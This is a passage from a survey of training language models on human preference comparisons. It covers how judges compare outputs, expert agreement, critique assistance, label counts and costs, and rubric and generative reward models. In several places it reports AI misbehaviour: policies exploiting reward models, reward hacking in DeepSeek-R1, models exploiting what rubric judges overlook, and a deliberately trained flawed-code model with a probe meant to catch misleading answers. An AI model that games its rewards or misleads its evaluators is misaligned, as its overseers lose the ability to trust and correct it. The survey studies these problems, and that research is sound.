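Wen and colleagues tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, could detect misleading answers so that they could be discarded. An earlier probe of this kind had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing on programs from a model trained in the ordinary way.

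### What people judge when they compare clips

Even careful judges can produce misleading labels if they compare clips by a different standard from the one the training method assumes. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that people instead judge how good the decisions in a clip were.

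One of their examples compares two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall but has not yet hit it. In the second, it is about to crash but escapes with a scrape. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so the first has the higher total reward, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

Their alternative uses regret, which measures how much a clip's decisions cost compared with the best possible ones. If V is the total reward that a perfect player could still collect from a given point, and the outcome of each action is certain, the regret of a clip is

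$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big(\text{reward during the clip} + V(\text{end})\big)$$

Suppose a robot loses one point per step and starts five steps from the exit of a maze, so V(start) is −5. In one clip it takes two steps towards the exit, and in the other it takes two steps away from it. Both clips have a total reward of −2. The first ends with V at −3, which gives a regret of 0, and the second ends with V at −7, which gives a regret of 4. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people would choose each clip half the time if they judged by total reward, but would choose the first 98% of the time if they judged by regret.

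Knox and colleagues collected human comparisons in a grid world, a simulated map that a vehicle crosses square by square. Regret predicted people's choices better than total reward did, and reward functions fitted with the regret model also produced better policies. The result fits the 2017 experiment on Enduro, in which people favoured any progress towards overtaking.

Regret also has a theoretical advantage. With unlimited comparisons from judges who follow the regret model, one can recover a reward function that leads to the same best behaviour as the true one. This isn't always possible when judges choose by total reward, for example if their choices contain no noise. But the regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less true of people with less expertise. An amateur watching chess can see that a player has lost a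 rook, but may not realise that giving it up was the best move.

If a training method depends on how people judge, another option is to change how they judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways to do this in a similar driving task. They showed some people the total reward or regret of each clip, trained others to judge by one of these measures, and changed only the wording of the question for a third group.

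Showing people the numbers and training them both brought their choices close to whichever model the researchers wanted. Only training is useful in practice, because nobody has the numbers when the reward is unknown. Rewording the question had a significant effect only for some models and settings, but it seems worth trying because it takes almost no effort.

Training did not reliably carry over to new kinds of tasks. For one of the two models, people's choices on the new task did not follow what they had learned at all. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that applying a learned model to a new kind of task was too tiring. A company whose annotators move between essays, code and medical questions would have the same difficulty, and might have to train them separately for each.

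They also note that most RLHF for language models treats a response as a single decision, and that these models of choice make the same predictions in that case. The difference between the models should matter more when people judge part of a long task, such as the first hour of an AI system's work on a large program. A judge might then have to decide whether the system is making good progress before seeing a finished result.

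### Experts comparing research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well experts agree on work with no answer key. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety research proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers per proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

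At first, two researchers choosing between the same pair of proposals for a question agreed 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68% on judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Each researcher's judgements were always compared with those of researchers from the other discussion pair, so the increase did not come simply from discussion partners persuading each other.

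These percentages show how often experts agree, which is not the same as how often they are right. But if one proposal in each pair really is better, and each expert is independently right with probability p, two experts agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Agreement of 53% then corresponds to an accuracy of about 62%, and agreement of 68% to about 80%. If the experts share biases, their true accuracy could be lower.

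The improvement took a lot of time. Scoring took 90 minutes for every 15 proposals, and discussion took another 60. Only 65 of the 353 judgements after discussion had strong confidence, so getting each one took about nine times as long as getting an ordinary judgement before discussion. Under the same assumptions, a judgement with 80% accuracy is worth about six with 62% accuracy for averaging out random mistakes. Collecting more ordinary judgements might therefore be just as efficient, although this estimate is very rough because 53% is so close to chance. Discussion can also correct mistakes that several people share, which collecting more judgements cannot.

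Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone did not know about relevant earlier work. More time or better tools might prevent both. But 23% of cases came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave, and 21% from different views about how to weigh importance, feasibility and novelty. A larger panel would only show which weighting is more popular.

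The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that another expert would agree on these clearer pairs 77% of the time. The best language model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, and the other 18 models were close to chance.

With 92 pairs and 19 models, one model could reach 60% by luck. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did better than luck, since its score rose steadily from 48% as it used more reasoning. But models released after it, such as Claude Opus 5, scored within the range expected from guessing. So in August 2026, a developer could not replace expert labels with cheap AI ones for this kind of work.

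Reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, but on only 18 pairs.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the experts nor the models had a fair chance. The experts spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and the models wrote little and could not search the web. Both might do better with more time, so the results are better evidence about quick expert judgements than about the best that experts can do. A project that needs thousands of labels would probably have to use quick judgements too.

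Matching experts' preferences may also be a poor measure of research ability. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight fixed research problems and scored the results of the experiments they designed. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the experts using less than half as much compute. The two results are compatible because choosing a worthwhile problem and solving a given one are different skills. But a model that designs better experiments than its judges might reasonably disagree with them about which experiments to run, and training it to match their preferences could then make its choices worse.

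### Helping people find mistakes

An AI system can point out flaws and leave the verdict to a person. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to criticise summaries. People who saw its criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The criticisms also helped people find flaws in summaries that others had written to mislead. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on assisting evaluators has not included such subtle, misleading errors, which matter most after RLHF.

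McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) did the same for code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Their model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, and on naturally occurring mistakes in ChatGPT's code, people preferred its criticisms to human ones 63% of the time. It also reported bugs that weren't there. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones, so their main contribution was to filter out false alarms.

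Both experiments measured flaws or bugs, and finding more of them doesn't improve comparisons by the same amount. A judge who finds three flaws in a response instead of two may still prefer it. Each criticism also takes time to check, especially if it is wrong, so labels could take longer to produce even as their quality improves.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes ten experiments in which people checked facts in AI-written text, one without help and nine with different kinds of help from an AI system. Help improved people's accuracy, but they relied too much on the system when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. They judged better when they saw only the evidence it had found. The system was also more accurate when its confidence was higher. Using its verdict when its confidence was high and a person's when it was low worked better than relying on either alone, and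 people only had to spend time on the low-confidence cases.

Assistance can also undermine the independence that makes voting useful. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small trial in which four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers, who wrote their own critiques, had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have helped people see the same real strengths and weaknesses, or it may have anchored them to one opinion. A trial on one paper can't show which. A developer who measures label quality by how often judges agree would count either as an improvement.

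### Dividing the task

People can also judge a long piece of work in parts. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had a model summarise short sections of a book, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People compared summaries at each stage and needed to read only the text being summarised. At 250 words a minute, a 100,000-word book takes almost seven hours to read, while a 1,000-word section takes four minutes.

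The savings are large, but quality fell substantially. The summaries matched human-written ones for only about 5% of books, and many read like a list of events. A judge who sees one section can't tell that a minor detail in it will decide the ending. Similarly, someone who checks a program one function at a time may miss that the functions don't work together.

Other tasks are hard because they need more kinds of expertise than one person has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes using labels from specialists who can rule out an answer but do not know the right one. For example, a heart specialist may be able to rule out a heart condition without knowing what illness the patient has.

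Suppose each question has K possible answers and a specialist rules out one wrong answer, chosen at random. If a model picks the ruled-out answer a fraction q of the time, its accuracy is

$$1 - (K-1)\,q$$

With four options, a model that picks the ruled-out answer 10% of the time is therefore right 70% of the time. These labels are less informative than ordinary ones, and in this example it takes about four times as many to measure accuracy equally precisely. They could still be worth using if no one can supply ordinary labels, or if the few people who can are very expensive. The method works best for questions with a fixed list of answers. A specialist who can rule out a diagnosis may have no comparable way to judge one part of a long report.

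## Developers' records of results, label counts and costs

Companies began training language models on human comparisons long before researchers ran most of these tests of human judges. Between 2019 and 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published detailed reports on five such projects. Over those years, the largest policies grew from 774 million parameters to as many as 175 billion, and the number of human labels rose from 60,000 to 1.4 million.

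### The first language models

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters. Labellers picked the best of four responses to each prompt, so they only had to read the prompt once.

In the easier tasks, the policy continued a passage from a book in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. After training on 5,000 labels, it beat the original GPT-2 in 88% of human judgements for cheerfulness and 86% for descriptiveness. Training on 20,000 labels instead made no clear difference.

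Summarisation went less well, despite high scores. People preferred summaries from a policy trained with 60,000 Scale AI labels to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. But the policy had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the original 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. People preferred the first three sentences of the original to the policy's summary 55% of the time for Reddit posts and 60% for news.

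Copying kept the summaries accurate, as the instructions asked, and nobody had told the labellers to penalise it. It is also quick to check for, so a labeller in a hurry might well reward it. But the researchers had wanted something else. When choosing among four summaries of a Reddit post, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the labellers only 46% of the time.

Ziegler and colleagues ran labelling and training at the same time, so by the time they identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. A bug in any part of the system also stopped all of it. On summaries, a policy trained on fresh labels won about 65% of comparisons against one trained on the same number of old labels, but fresh labels did not help with the style tasks. They decided to collect labels in batches in future. The difficulty of labelling during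 training is a practical obstacle to the continuous labelling that worked well in Asghari and colleagues' simulations.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) followed that advice in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They sent out large batches of comparisons, gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labellers then agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

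"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" used 64,832 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and trained policies with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. People preferred the smaller policy's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. They preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries even more often, but those summaries were also longer, and the extra length accounted for about a third of the policy's advantage over an imitation-trained model of the same size.

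All this took labellers thousands of hours. Even 2,000 hours would be almost two minutes per comparison, compared with about four seconds in 2017. Reinforcement learning for the larger policy took about 320 GPU-days, the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 320 days. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to about $15,000, and 2,000 hours of labelling at the 2017 minimum wage would cost about the same. Labelling probably cost more than that, but the costs of labelling and reinforcement learning may still have been similar, as they were for Atari.

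### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from one task to almost anything that OpenAI's customers typed. They started from versions of GPT-3 with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, which the models learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. These rankings contain between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, but pairs from the same ranking overlap, so they provide less information than the same number of separate comparisons.

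In the best-known result, people preferred the responses of the trained 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the trained 175-billion-parameter model's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. The larger trained model also made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarisation, where everything in the answer should come from the prompt.

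Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' prompts, human feedback improved helpfulness more than making the model 100 times larger. This is strong evidence that the method was economical at the time. However, GPT-3 was a weak baseline for following instructions because it had learned only to predict text from the internet, and it might respond to a request for a story with more requests for stories.

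### Anthropic's weekly updates and Llama 2

A month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic reported on policies with up to 52 billion parameters in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People chatted with a model and chose between two responses at every turn, which gave about four comparisons per conversation. They chose the better response when the task was helpfulness. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful one.

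The first 86,000 comparisons covered responses from an early model, and another 54,000 came from conversations in which an early reward model preselected the responses, usually from 16 samples. The researchers collected the last 22,000 over about five weeks, retraining the reward model and the policy roughly once a week. Weekly retraining is far slower than the online procedures in the simulations, but people and software could keep up with it, and it clearly improved the policy.

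Bai and colleagues supervised their labellers lightly, checking their writing but not their judgments of responses. The researchers agreed with the labellers on only 63% of pairs. They did not expect labellers to check facts, and labellers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. Even so, people preferred the final policy's responses to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, though the researchers caution that this may not reflect performance on real tasks.

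RLHF made small models worse at standard language tests. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when they had no examples in the prompt, and did as well as before when they had some.

The researchers also split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy using one of them. Both reward models gave the policy similar scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for training gave higher scores than the other, so the policy had started to exploit errors specific to that reward model. Larger reward models were more robust to this. These results are consistent with the simulated experiments on overoptimisation, although the labels here came from people.

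Meta collected far more labels for *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), a family of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and marked how much better their choice was. They produced 1,418,091 comparisons over many weekly batches. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, partly because safe answers to dangerous requests are often unhelpful.

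Touvron and colleagues stopped collecting example answers after 27,540, because the model's own answers were often as good as what annotators wrote, and put more effort into collecting comparisons. They trained five successive versions of the chat model. For the first four, the 70-billion-parameter model wrote many responses to each prompt, and Meta trained it to imitate the one that the reward model scored highest. The third version got worse at writing rhyming poems, which the researchers fixed by bringing back the best responses from earlier rounds. Only the fifth version added reinforcement learning.

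Human evaluators preferred Meta's final 70-billion-parameter model to ChatGPT on 36% of prompts, preferred ChatGPT on 32.5%, and rated the two equal on 31.5%. The prompts included no coding or reasoning. When Meta stopped collecting labels, the reward models were still getting more accurate with more data.

| Report | Largest policy, parameters | Human labels | How people labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
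| Ziegler and colleagues | 774 million | 60,000 choices among four | During training |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 6.7 billion | 64,832 comparisons | Large batches |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 175 billion | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | Mostly before reinforcement learning |
| Bai and colleagues | 52 billion | About 162,000 comparisons | Batches, then weekly updates |
| Touvron and colleagues | 70 billion | 1.4 million comparisons | Weekly batches |

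### How much the reward model contributed

Each report is good evidence that the complete procedure it describes worked. The reward model's share of the improvement is much harder to determine, because the developers also added example answers, new prompts and extra training.

For InstructGPT, the most useful baseline is a 175-billion-parameter model that had learned only from the example answers. The full version beat it 73% of the time. This excludes the effect of the examples, but the full version also used more human work, and OpenAI could have paid the same contractors to write more examples instead. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to test this alternative but couldn't afford to collect enough high-quality summaries. Their results therefore show that comparisons improved the policy, but not that they were the best use of the labellers' time.

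Bai and colleagues' experiment is less confounded in this respect because it had no stage in which the model imitated human-written answers. Their weekly updates are harder to interpret because each week brought newer labels, more labels, and probably better labellers. They therefore ran a separate experiment that held the amount of data fixed, and its results supported their conclusion that fresh labels help.

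The *Llama 2* report is the least helpful on this question because the labels, the reward models and the training method all changed between versions. The smaller models also learned from responses that the largest one had written, so some of their improvement came from imitating a better model.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether InstructGPT had learned only the tastes of the 40 contractors who trained it. People who had supplied no training labels preferred its outputs about as often as the contractors did. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of new labellers with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they had learned from. So the policy had not learned only those 40 people's tastes. But new labellers can share a bias with the old ones, and a similar test in 2019 might well have found that new labellers liked copied sentences too.

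Outsiders can rarely check these records. OpenAI released its summary comparisons and Anthropic released its helpfulness comparisons, but according to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with all of its human preference data. Developers also have less reason to publish a long report about a failed project, so the five reports probably overstate how often the method works.

### The computing bill

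Ouyang and colleagues published the clearest figures for computation, in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day.

| Stage, for the 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Imitating example answers | 4.9 | 0.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.6% |

The share for *Llama 2* was probably similar. Pretraining the 70-billion-parameter model took 1,720,320 GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning took 200 to 400 steps of about 330 seconds each, or 18 to 37 hours. If Meta used 1,000 GPUs, reinforcement learning took about 1% to 2% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. This estimate leaves out the earlier rounds, in which the model generated many responses per prompt.

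Training a reward model also takes little compute. Lambert explains that developers usually train on the comparisons only once, because a reward model trained on them repeatedly tends to memorise them. Meta had 2.9 million comparisons, including 1.5 million from public datasets. One pass through all of them would process about 3.5 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the 2 trillion tokens used in pretraining.

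The reward model must also score every response during reinforcement learning. As a rule of thumb, a language model needs about 2 operations per parameter to process a token and about 6 to learn from it. Suppose the policy has N parameters. Writing the responses takes 2N operations per token, running the starting policy for the KL penalty takes another 2N, and updating the policy takes 6N. Many systems also train a value network, which predicts the reward while a response is still incomplete. With V parameters, it adds about 8V. If the reward model has R parameters, its share of the computation is then about

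$$\frac{2R}{10N + 8V + 2R}$$

Stiennon and colleagues made all these networks the same size, so the reward model accounts for 10% of the computation. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with only 6 billion parameters, partly to save computation. If the value network was also that size, the reward model accounted for about 0.7% of the computation. Enlarging both networks to 175 billion parameters would have almost doubled the total computation, mostly because of the value network.

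The reward model's share of the running time is usually smaller than its share of the operations, because it processes a finished response in one pass while the policy generates one token at a time. A reward model that generated a long analysis before each score would lose this advantage.

### The price of a comparison

The labels for *Llama 2* probably cost far more than the reinforcement learning. At $1 each, the low end of Lambert's range, 1.4 million comparisons would have cost $1.4 million. If GPUs cost $2 an hour, the final round of reinforcement learning would have cost between $37,000 and $73,000, and pretraining the largest model about $3.4 million. The labels would then have cost 41% as much as pretraining, or the same amount at $2.43 per label.

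Labelling companies advertise lower prices than Lambert's. Digital Divide Data puts general comparisons at well under a dollar to several dollars each, and expert ones substantially higher. A sample order on the website of OpenTrain, which connects developers with freelance labellers, lists 480 comparisons at $0.85 each. These prices come from sales materials, and the cheapest labels may also need the most checking. The prices are consistent with about $1 for a short, general comparison.

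For experts, it makes more sense to estimate costs from hourly pay and the time a judgement takes. A feature on data workers, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes an offer of copywriting work from $45 an hour through Mercor, which supplies AI developers with professionals. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Advertised rates may be higher than what most people earn, but the range is wide enough that labelling costs depend heavily on which experts are hired.

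Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost $36, or about 0.7 cents each. If an expert earning $100 an hour compared two long legal memos and spent an hour on each, the comparison would cost $200, about 28,000 times as much. Five thousand such comparisons would cost $1 million and take 10,000 hours, about five years of full-time work for one person. At $400 an hour, each comparison would cost $800.

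The developer also has to pay the supplier. Mercor pays its contractors about two-thirds of its revenue. At that rate, an expert who earns $100 an hour costs the developer $150 an hour, and the $200 comparison costs $300.

### How many labels it takes to matter

The table assumes a training run with $100 million of computing, a figure chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and gives the number of comparisons that would add 1%, 10% or 100% to the run's cost. For a run ten times as expensive, the numbers of comparisons would be ten times as large.

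| Price per comparison | 1% ($1 million) | 10% ($10 million) | 100% ($100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 cents (2017 estimate) | 140 million | 1.4 billion | 14 billion |
| $1 | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| $10 | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| $200 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| $800 | 1,250 | 12,500 | 125,000 |

At the 2017 price, the cost of labels would be negligible for any developer. A dataset as large as Meta's would add 1.4% to the cost of the training run at $1 per comparison and 14% at $10. At $200, it would cost $284 million, almost three times as much as the run, and even Anthropic's 162,000 comparisons from 2022 would cost $32 million.

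Improving a reward model only by adding labels becomes very expensive at these prices. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised their reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8 points. Doubling their dataset would cost about $65,000 at $1 per comparison and $13 million at $200. If accuracy improved at the same rate on expert work, using a larger reward model would be a much cheaper way to raise it than buying more labels.

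Methods that need fewer labels are also more valuable when labels are expensive. A tenfold reduction like the one Asghari and colleagues measured would cut 50,000 expert comparisons to 5,000 and save $9 million. AI labels would save even more, but they are hardest to trust on questions that need expert judgement.

Waiting for labels could be as much of a problem as paying for them. If each comparison took two hours instead of five minutes, the 26 hours of labelling in Asghari and colleagues' online procedure would become 26 days, even with 64 experts available day and night. Collecting expert labels in a few large batches avoids most of this delay but loses some of the benefit of fresh labels.

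### What laboratories spend on human data

AI developers do not publish what they spend on human comparisons, but their suppliers' revenue gives some idea of the scale. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises a financial document, obtained by The Information, with first-half 2026 results for Mercor, one of these suppliers. Mercor's revenue was $614 million, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In June, its annualised revenue was $2 billion.

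So these developers together paid Mercor about $559 million in six months, more than the cost of computing for five $100 million runs. They also buy from Scale AI, Surge AI and others, so their total spending is larger. Investors seem to expect further growth. In November, Mercor's chief executive announced that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*).

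Much of this money pays for work other than comparisons. In one project that 凤凰网 describes, several hundred people wrote questions for a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and then a detailed list of what makes an answer ideal. Each task took hours. In another project, people rated conversations on criteria such as tone and whether the chatbot had followed instructions. If a tenth of the $559 million went to comparisons, it would buy about 5.6 million at $10 each or 280,000 at $200 each.

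Developers also pay high prices for other kinds of human data. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on Chinese data companies, reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of what a user did in an application, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a work task. Ten thousand of the application records would cost between $1.5 million and $4.4 million.

Buyers have become more careful as a result. According to 虎嗅网, they now calculate the return on data purchases, test how a model changes when they leave out a dataset, and blacklist suppliers of messy data. Such tests could show how much human comparisons still contribute to the largest models, but developers who pay for them have little reason to share the results with competitors.

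## Preference rewards in the largest training runs since 2025

Developers rarely reveal how much human comparisons contribute to their largest models, but several publish which rewards they use for which tasks. Reinforcement learning has become a much larger part of training. In 2023, the final round of reinforcement learning for Llama 2 took 200 to 400 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model for 10,400 steps of 512 responses each, or about 5.3 million responses in total.

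Paying people $1 per comparison to compare all of these answers in pairs would have cost about $2.7 million, 13 times the $202,000 that DeepSeek estimates for the computing. Reward models exist to avoid this expense, but DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without one and used simple programs to check the answers instead.

### Rewards from a check

A reward is verifiable if a program can compute it by checking the result. For a maths problem, the model writes its final answer in a set format, and the program compares it with the known answer. For a coding problem, it runs the model's code on test cases. R1-Zero got one reward for a correct result and another for separating its reasoning from its answer with the required markers, but none for the quality of its reasoning.

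The model learns from the differences between its own attempts at a question. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each question and calculated an advantage for each one:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are right and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The right responses then have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones have an advantage of −0.58.

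If all 16 responses to a question are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all 16 attempts with probability 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. The model also learns nothing from questions it always gets right, so for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA removed prompts that its model consistently answered correctly and sorted the rest by difficulty.

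These rewards require no comparisons but still require other human work. DeepSeek took 7,655 problems from two programming contest sites that keep their test cases private. A language model wrote programs to generate new test cases. DeepSeek used contestants' correct submissions to remove faulty tests and incorrect submissions to find tests that could detect mistakes.

Developers can also buy tasks from experts. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training an NVIDIA model with 120 billion parameters on five datasets from Surge AI, a company that sells human data. Before training, the model often started an office task without looking for the information it needed. After training on tool-use tasks, the share of test tasks in which it never opened the inbox or the messaging application Slack fell from 74.3% to 41.2%. The experts passed on their knowledge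 by building the tasks and did not need to compare the model's responses.

### Rewards from written criteria

Many tasks have no single right answer but do have features that a good answer should include. A rubric reward lists these features for each prompt, and a language model checks whether the response has them. If the criteria have weights w and the judge gives each a mark c of 0 or 1, a common form of the reward is

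$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about chest pain. The rubric might give a weight of 3 to advising emergency care, 1 to asking about other symptoms and 1 to using plain language. A response that advises emergency care in plain language but doesn't ask about other symptoms would score 4 out of 5, or 0.8.

*PaperGym* (2026), on training models to write research plans, notes that this approach requires running the judge several times for each response and lets the policy exploit whatever the judge overlooks. With ten criteria and 512 responses per step, the judge would make 5,120 decisions. That is far cheaper than asking people, but it takes much more compute than comparing two numbers.

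Rubrics can give partial credit, which helps when a model fails every attempt. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), a model had to rewrite questions for a search system. With a pass-or-fail reward, 18.34% of the groups of attempts had no successes. The researchers combined a measure of search results with a rubric based on experts' judgement, so the better of two failed attempts could earn a higher reward.

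Before training, they checked the rubric scores against held-out human labels. They also checked that the rubric scored good rewrites above poor ones, such as exact copies of the question, and ranked rewrites in the order experts preferred. They used human judgements to test the reward rather than to train it, which takes far fewer judgements. If a judge agrees with people 80% of the time, about 400 comparisons would be enough to measure that rate to within 4 percentage points.

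Rubrics can also supplement checks such as unit tests, which show whether a program works but not whether the system that wrote it worked sensibly. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a judge with a rubric helped choose which of a coding system's attempts to use for further fine-tuning. This encouraged better working habits and improved results on new tasks, even though the judge was not an expert programmer. People no longer had to compare responses, but they had to write a rubric in advance describing a good one, which remained difficult and largely manual.

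### Reward models that write before they score

A generative reward model is a language model that, unlike a conventional reward model, writes an assessment before it gives a score. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA built one from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. It reads a conversation and two possible replies, discusses the strengths and weaknesses of both, then scores each for helpfulness and gives another score for how the two rank against each other.

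NVIDIA trained this reward model by reinforcement learning, with eight attempts at each of 128 prompts per step, and its benchmark results improved steadily. This training treats judging as a task with a checkable answer, since a program can compare the reward model's verdict with the label on a comparison. Human comparisons can therefore supply the correct answers for training the reward model, even when people never judge the policy that it trains. But if the labels favour confident mistakes, the reward model will learn to produce reasons for preferring them.

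NVIDIA cites several earlier papers as evidence that generative reward models work better on unfamiliar responses than Bradley-Terry models, which should make them harder to exploit. Generative reward models also take more computation. If the reward model is as large as the policy and writes assessments as long as the responses, its share of the computation would depend on how many pairs it read, by the rule of thumb used earlier for InstructGPT and assuming no value network.

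| Reward for 16 responses to one prompt | Share of computation |
|---|---|
| Conventional reward model, each response once | 17% |
| Generative, 16 pairs with each response in two | 38% |
| Generative, all 120 pairs | 82% |

These figures exclude the extra running time needed to write the assessments. A developer who saves money on human labels this way may spend some of that money on computing.

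People can also help train a reward model by explaining their choices. *EnGRICH* (2026) adds a limited number of human critiques to the training of generative reward models. This raised results on all seven benchmarks for two base models, and improved both the reward models' choices and their written assessments. A critique contains more information than a choice but takes longer to write.

### How DeepSeek-R1 used preferences

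Training with only rule-based rewards raised R1-Zero's accuracy on a US maths competition for school students from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. But the model's responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the training did little to improve its writing or its answers to general questions.

DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, R1, in several stages. It first fine-tuned the model on a few thousand readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards and an extra reward for keeping to one language. Next, it collected about 600,000 reasoning examples with correct answers, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, and fine-tuned the model on all of them. A second stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400, for general questions,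 and kept the rule-based rewards for reasoning.

DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 comparisons made by an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than by people. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the responses in random order. DeepSeek averaged the four verdicts and kept only the pairs with a clear difference. It also kept the lengths of preferred and rejected responses similar overall, so that the reward model would not simply learn to reward length. The reward model scored only the final answer that users see. DeepSeek trained a separate safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses marked as safe or unsafe.

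Human labels for the 66,000 pairs would have cost $66,000 at $1 each, compared with about $82,000 for R1's computing. At $10 each, they would have cost $660,000, more than twice the $294,000 that DeepSeek reports for the whole project, excluding salaries and the pretraining of the base model. Label prices could therefore still matter for a run of this size, and DeepSeek avoided this cost by using an AI judge.

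DeepSeek had a different reason for excluding neural reward models from the reasoning tasks. It had found that policies exploit these models during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining the models would take a lot of computing and complicate the process. Cheaper labels would not solve either problem. Online RLHF might solve the exploitation problem, but it would add the kind of complication that DeepSeek wanted to avoid.

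### A rising reward and a falling coding score

The same concern limited the use of preferences for general questions. DeepSeek warns that more steps with the preference reward may lead to reward hacking, and plots one example in an appendix. As training continued, the helpfulness reward model's score rose while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell.

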